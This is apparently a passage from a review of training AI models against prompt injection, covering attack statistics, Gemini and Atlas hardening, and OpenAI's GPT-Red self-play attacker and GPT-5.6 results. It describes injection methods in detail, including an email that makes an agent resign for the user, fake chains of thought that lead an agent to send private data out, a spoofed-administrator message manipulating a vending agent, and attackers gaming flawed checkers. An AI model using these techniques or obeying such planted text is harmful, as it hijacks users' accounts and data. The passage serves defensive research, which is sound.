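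| Qwen, TAP, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen on AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | – | 8.8% |

The average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following rose slightly after training, from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen. Without attacks, Qwen completed 89.7% of AgentDojo's tasks before training and 90.7% after.

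These are the strongest results here for training against prompt injection. They are also evidence that training on attacks prepared in advance can work, although it had made MixAT's models less robust. None of the attacks used to train Qwen were designed for it, yet with the new loss it was about as robust as Llama. With the old loss, training on the prepared injections helped Qwen much less against the two search attacks.

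The AgentDojo figure comes from only 80 cases. The attack succeeded in 7 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. The tests also used only automated attackers, although human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' contest had succeeded where a similar automated search failed. The method assumes that the agent knows which text to trust, and it does not protect against a user who asks for something harmful.

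### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If p is 1% and n is 800, this is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 99.97%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would almost certainly fail at least once against someone who can try 800 times.

Real attempts are not independent, because they share a target and an attacker. Some tasks are also much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the other 99. The average success rate for a single attempt is again 1%, but 800 attempts at every task still break only 1% of the tasks. A single-attempt rate of 1% can therefore lead to a success rate anywhere from 1% to 99.97% after 800 attempts.

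PISmith's results against DataSentinel show a strong effect of this kind. Single attempts succeeded 52% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded 99.9% of the time, but the measured rate was 63%. Going from one attempt to ten raised the rate from 91% to 99% on one set of questions, but only from 2% to 3% on a task that involved finding a passage in a long text. DataSentinel had reduced the model's accuracy on that task to 8% even without an attack.

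Extrapolating from early attempts may instead underestimate the danger if the attacker learns from its failures, because its 700th attempt can be much better than its first.

Under the simple formula, the SecPO result on AgentDojo, a success rate of 8.8% after 800 attempts, would require a chance of about 1 in 8,700 per attempt. Successes would then be spread almost evenly over the 800 attempts, with half coming after the 400th. The median success actually took 96 queries to the model. Seven successes are thin evidence, but they suggest that a few tasks were fairly easy to attack and most were very hard. The rate for 800 attempts cannot be reliably estimated from fewer attempts.

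### When two figures can be compared

Two robustness figures are comparable only if the attackers had similar access to the model and similar knowledge of the defence. An attacker may see the model's weights, its output probabilities or only its replies. Knowledge of the defence alone raised the success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%. Chen and colleagues' main tests assume an attacker without the weights, which suits a model that a company runs on its own servers. But anyone can download the weights of their trained models and could use gradients to attack those models.

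A fair comparison also has to match the number of attempts, including those made in training. PISmith makes ten attempts per task, compared with 800 for a search, but training its attacker has already taken about 15,000 queries to the defended model. That training is reused for every later target, so PISmith needs fewer queries in total for someone with many targets, while a search may need fewer for someone with one.

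It also matters whether the attacker was retrained, or ran a new search, against the finished defence. PIGuard let through 26.7% of the adaptive attacks in Liu and colleagues' study of malicious instructions, 71% of those in Nasr and colleagues' study, and 82% of PISmith's single attempts. The tasks and models differed, so the attacker explains only part of the gap. Retraining is not enough if the attacker learns badly, which can be checked by comparing it with fixed attacks on the same defended model. The attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B did not beat the fixed attacks.

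Finally, papers should report each attack success rate alongside the same model version's score on harmless tasks. Shah and colleagues compared ACT with a method that trains the model's replies instead of its activations. On Phi-4-reasoning, the RL attacker's injections succeeded less often with that method (42.6% of examples) than with ACT (49.5%), but the model's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%, compared with 66.8% for ACT. The harmless tasks should also resemble the ones under attack, because a multiple-choice test such as MMLU can't show whether an agent now ignores information it needs from a web page.

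## 2025–2026: trained attackers in the making of commercial models

Unlike most outside researchers, a company that attacks its own model can show the attacker the model's private reasoning, pay for far more attempts, and retrain the model before releasing it. Google and OpenAI have described using automated attackers in this way, mainly to protect assistants that read email and web pages.

### Hardening Gemini

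In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something an assistant will read, rather than addressing the assistant directly. For example, an email might tell an assistant with access to the user's inbox to forward private data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind prepared its Gemini models for such attacks.

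According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the company first tried defences that leave the model unchanged, such as marking untrusted text, asking the model to check its own answer, and filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability. These defences looked promising against fixed attacks, but marking and self-checking became much less effective once the attacks adapted to them.

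Google then fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios in which automated attackers had placed injections aimed at sensitive information. This taught the model to ignore the injected instruction and finish what the user had asked for.

Google DeepMind reports that this lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting Gemini's performance on normal tasks. The company acknowledges that no model is completely immune and says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, with filters and other safeguards around the model.

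### An attacker for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained with RL to hijack this agent.

The attacker can test an injection before committing to it. A simulator runs the agent on the injected text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and can repeat the process several times. If the reasoning shows, for example, that the agent flagged an email address as suspicious, the attacker can change the address. A result of "failed" alone wouldn't show what to change. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

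In one demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent opened the email, treated the instructions as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf.

Most earlier automated attacks had produced simpler failures, such as making the model output a particular phrase or make a single wrong tool call. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The company chose RL partly because it can learn from a success signal that arrives only at the end of a long task. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

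OpenAI retrained the agent, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and by 22 December 2025 had released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a trained attacker can find serious faults in a commercial product, but it includes no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it doesn't show how much harder the retrained agent was to hijack. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

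### What GPT-Red may change

OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, is much larger. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* how the company trained it and used it to harden GPT-5.6, a family of chat models. They argue that ordinary adversarial training with RL has too few attacks to learn from. Developers usually collect attacks from human testers, prompted language models and real incidents, and a model can learn to resist those particular attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of ordinary adversarial training.

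GPT-Red mainly writes indirect and direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, which the model should rank above the user's. For example, the user might try to get a PIN that the developer has told the model never to reveal.

To get enough variety, Wallace and colleagues converted the tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' general abilities. The program interrupts the defender partway through a task and lets GPT-Red change one part of what the defender is about to read:

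| Defender's task | What GPT-Red may edit |
|---|---|
| Browsing the web | The text of one website |
| Using email or a calendar | One item, such as an email's body or an event's description |
| Calling a developer's functions | The output of one function |
| Writing code | Selected local files, or the output of one tool |
| Operating a computer through screenshots | A fixed region of the page, such as an advertisement or a comment |
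| Searching for documents and images | One image, which it may add or replace |

GPT-Red is not allowed to touch privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. Within the slot it controls, its attacks on agents are close to unrestricted in the sense used for earlier attackers, because it doesn't have to preserve the wording or meaning of an existing injection. The rest of the defender's task stays the same.

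GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text of the part it is allowed to edit. It also has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It writes an attack to a file and submits the file to the tool, which inserts the attack, runs the defender and returns the outcome. Depending on the task, the outcome can include the defender's full sequence of actions, its token probabilities and feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and resubmit it until it reaches its query limit.

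GPT-Red can write code, so it can also automate the search. In one case, it found a secret four-digit PIN by dividing the possibilities into groups and using the defender's answers to narrow them down. If each answer identified one group out of ten, four queries would be enough to find one PIN among 10,000. In another case, it wrote a script that ran five versions of an attack five times each and counted the defender's answers.

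### The training loop

Each pass through the training loop has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what it should achieve, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside address. It gives GPT-Red this goal and the information a real attacker would have.
3. GPT-Red tests attacks on the defender and submits a final one. The program discards the defender's earlier test runs.
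4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. The program scores both sides.
7. RL updates the weights of both GPT-Red and the defender.

The validity checks in step 4 use both ordinary code and language models. They may require the attack to fit the normal format of a tool's output or stay under a certain length. Without these checks, GPT-Red could win by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. When the attack replaces an original image, it must also leave the user's task solvable. If the user asked for a figure in a financial document, the altered page still has to contain it.

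In agent tasks, GPT-Red earns its reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns its reward if it ignores the injection and completes the user's task. The two rewards are therefore not exact opposites. For example, neither side earns its reward if the defender notices the injection and abandons the task. This discourages the defender from stopping whenever it sees an unexpected sentence.

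For direct injections, a program can often check the result exactly, for instance by searching the reply for a forbidden word. In those cases, a success for the attacker usually counts as a failure for the defending model, and vice versa.

Jailbreaks need a more subjective score. A judge rates how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible, and GPT-Red is trained to raise this rating while the defender is trained to lower it. To limit cheating, one filter rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, because the reply would tell the user nothing new. A second filter rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation.

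Even an exact check can reward an attack that does not show the defender obeying the wrong person. In one task, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. This exploited a flaw in the checking program, which counted Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe ambiguous cases like this as a common trick of their attackers. In another task, the instructions required valid JSON, a strict data format, and the attacker asked for an object nested at least 50 levels deep. This exploited the defender's limited ability to keep count of the brackets.

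### Why several defenders reduce mode collapse

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often came to use only a few kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, made the attacks more varied.

Suppose there are three tricks and three defenders, and each defender is vulnerable to a different trick. An attacker that always uses the same trick succeeds a third of the time. One that first tests the tricks on each defender finds the right one within three queries and can succeed every time. RL therefore rewards the attacker for testing each defender, whereas an attacker trained against a single defender needs only one trick.

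Training against many defenders keeps the attacker from relying on a single trick only if the defenders fall for different tricks. If one trick worked on all three, the attacker could use it every time. The attacker must also be able to query the defender before submitting, as GPT-Red's querying tool allows, because otherwise it couldn't tell which trick to use.

The researchers checked this by training an attacker against nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed. They then tried the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. Many did not work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses particular to each model.

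Letting the defenders learn also helped. When only the attacker trained, it became good at beating the defender it faced but did worse against others and was more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. When both sides trained, the attacker's success rate rose as it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Attacks began as crude commands to ignore previous instructions and later became more elaborate. Later versions of the attacker beat nearly every version of the defender more often than earlier ones did, so the attacker showed little sign of forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

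For the final training run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of earlier models and GPT-5.5. The run used roughly as much computation as the RL stage of a recent commercial GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published RL run devoted to safety. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would still follow instructions and use tools well.

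### Frozen, tool-using and trained attackers

GPT-Red combines a capable starting model, a tool for testing attacks, and RL. Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find out what the tool and RL each contribute. These experiments used direct injections, and the attacker started from an internal model that OpenAI calls "helpful-only". In the self-play runs, the defender was a smaller GPT-5-series model.

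In the first experiment, the attacker's weights stayed fixed. The attacker used a set number of queries either to make independent attempts or to refine its attacks step by step. Refining worked better, and its advantage was largest with many queries.

The next experiment compared defenders trained against three attackers. The first was a frozen model that followed a prompt and could not query the defender. The second was also frozen but could query the defender with a tool. The third learned along with the defender through RL. The defender trained against this third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

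Every defender here faced generated attacks, unlike in the Self-RedTeam comparison, so the third attacker's advantage over the second came from its continued learning. *AgentSafeEvo* had found a similar advantage with a much smaller model.

The tests probably favoured defenders trained against a learning attacker, though, because those defenders were more likely to have seen similar attacks. Of the six sets of direct injection attacks, four came entirely from trained attackers, and a fifth mixed attacks from trained and frozen ones. Only TensorTrust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game, came from a clearly different source. Separate results for TensorTrust would better show whether the advantage extends to human attackers. The experiment also doesn't compare generated attacks with small perturbations, which none of the defenders trained on.

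### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar tasks using scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025, in which people wrote indirect injections against AI agents. The researchers replaced the human attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

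Being able to test attacks on the defender accounts for part of this lead. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the human contestants. With access to the defender, it did considerably better, and GPT-Red did better still. The 84% and 13% therefore don't measure skill under equal conditions, since the first comes from a trained model that could repeatedly test its attacks on a copy of the target and the second from the recorded results of a contest. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

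GPT-Red's strangest discovery was the fake chain of thought, which imitates the reasoning a model writes for itself before answering. GPT-Red wrote a search result that copied the defender's reasoning style, cited a company policy that didn't exist, and concluded that the defender should run a command sending private data to an outside server. The defender treated the text as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command.

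Two further tests were closer to real use. In the first, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes messages from customers. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then sent the live agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The attack got Vendy to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

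In the other test, GPT-Red had to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data in ten scenarios, and it could apply what it learned in one scenario to the next. GPT-5.5, using the same tools, made similar progress on the easy scenarios but then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. Each attacker made three runs. The size of GPT-Red's lead is uncertain because there were only ten scenarios, but the contest results showed the same pattern.

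### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play. It then added GPT-Red's injections to the RL training of GPT-5.6, so the commercial model never needed to learn to write attacks itself. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal so that others can't use it to attack real systems.

The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept one set of tasks from each broad area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks out of training to use as tests. The table shows the main results, with the attack success rate (ASR) as a share of attempts.

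| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | How the test worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version | ASR of 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | GPT-Red attacked in the contest scenarios | ASR below 4% |
| Fake chains of thought | Fixed attacks from an earlier trained attacker | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Held-out attacks, tasks and areas | The stronger attacks, and tasks unlike those in training | Above 50% resisted, and up to 89% |
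| Human contest attacks | Fixed attacks from the 2025 contest | All resisted, after correcting one scoring error |

The first and fourth rows could give opposite impressions of GPT-5.6. A rate of 0.05% is one successful attack in 2,000, but in the held-out tests the model failed at least 11% of the time and in some cases nearly half the time. The researchers chose many of the held-out attacks because they were unusually strong, and scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100%. Even so, the held-out tests are the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted many attacks in agentic coding, which it hadn't trained on. This suggests that it learned something more general than GPT-Red's phrases.

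Later figures are further evidence that indirect injections are the harder problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 documentation on 3 August with average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the fastest version. The rate for Sol is about one attempt in 27, or 75 times the rate for direct injections. An attacker who can keep trying will succeed more often than these averages suggest. But Wallace and colleagues ran the contest test without the filters and monitoring used in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

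GPT-Red's own failure rate against GPT-5.6 is also less reassuring than it looks. The test was harder than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But GPT-Red had been trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5, and its attacks were then used to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had therefore had a chance to adapt to the kinds of attack GPT-Red tended to use, while GPT-Red's weights had not been updated against GPT-5.6. A new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a much harder test.

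The perfect score on human attacks has a similar limitation, because people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed.

### How much GPT-Red contributed

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% on fake chains of thought is between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, which are several releases apart. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to give developers' instructions priority over users', but without attacks from self-play. GPT-5.6's training also differed in many other ways. The OpenAI announcement offers a closer comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on the hardest direct-injection test as the company's best commercial model from four months earlier. Even so, GPT-Red is not the only difference between those two models.

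OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the first release, reports several models' scores on two sets of known indirect injections, with higher scores meaning more resistance. Connectors are links to services such as email.

| Model | Attacks through connectors | Stronger attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
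| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

On the connector test, nearly all the improvement came with GPT-5.2, when the score rose from 64.9% to 97.1%. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI had used early versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, but according to OpenAI's announcement, it first used them for GPT-5.3. The early versions could have contributed to the rise only if the paper is right, and even then the scores don't show how much.

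The connector test can no longer separate recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update to the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT. The updated Sol again scored 100%, as had GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models it replaced. The search and function-call test is more useful, since the failure rate fell from 30.3% for GPT-5.4 to 9.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's attacks may well explain much of this drop, but according to both accounts, GPT-5.4 had also trained on attacks from an earlier version. The figures therefore reflect several successive attackers, as well as everything else that changed between the models.

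Greater general ability alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Terra and Luna are less capable than Sol, but all three resist injections about equally well. Terra scores highest on the search and function-call test, and Luna fails least often against GPT-Red's indirect attacks. These differences are too small to rank the models, but if robustness came mainly from general ability, Sol should have had a clear lead.

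GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, on attacks that develop over several turns, and on images. OpenAI's preview system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resists multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 and other recent models. The improvement in resistance was therefore concentrated in the kinds of attack GPT-Red had practised most. This fits the view that the attacks caused the improvement, but also suggests that the benefit didn't spread far to other kinds of attack. OpenAI was still revising the jailbreak test, however, and describes its results as provisional.

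A clearer answer would require comparing two versions of GPT-5.6 that differ only in whether they trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The experiment with frozen and trained attackers is the closest substitute, but it used a smaller defender and only direct injections.

It is also hard to judge how much the training reduced the model's usefulness. OpenAI reports that it tested for over-refusal and that the model's normal abilities were unaffected. That is plausible, because GPT-Red's defenders had to complete their tasks to earn a reward, but the announcement doesn't give the over-refusal rates. The most relevant figure would be how often GPT-5.6 ignores legitimate instructions in files and web pages, such as a project's notes on how to run its tests, since a model trained to distrust such text could easily become too distrustful.

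All of these robustness results come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the main tests without GPT-Red. TechRepublic points out that independent testing is still needed to show how well the results carry over to other applications. Outside researchers could do that testing without GPT-Red by training their own attackers through ordinary access to GPT-5.6, much as Yin and colleagues did with GPT-5-nano.
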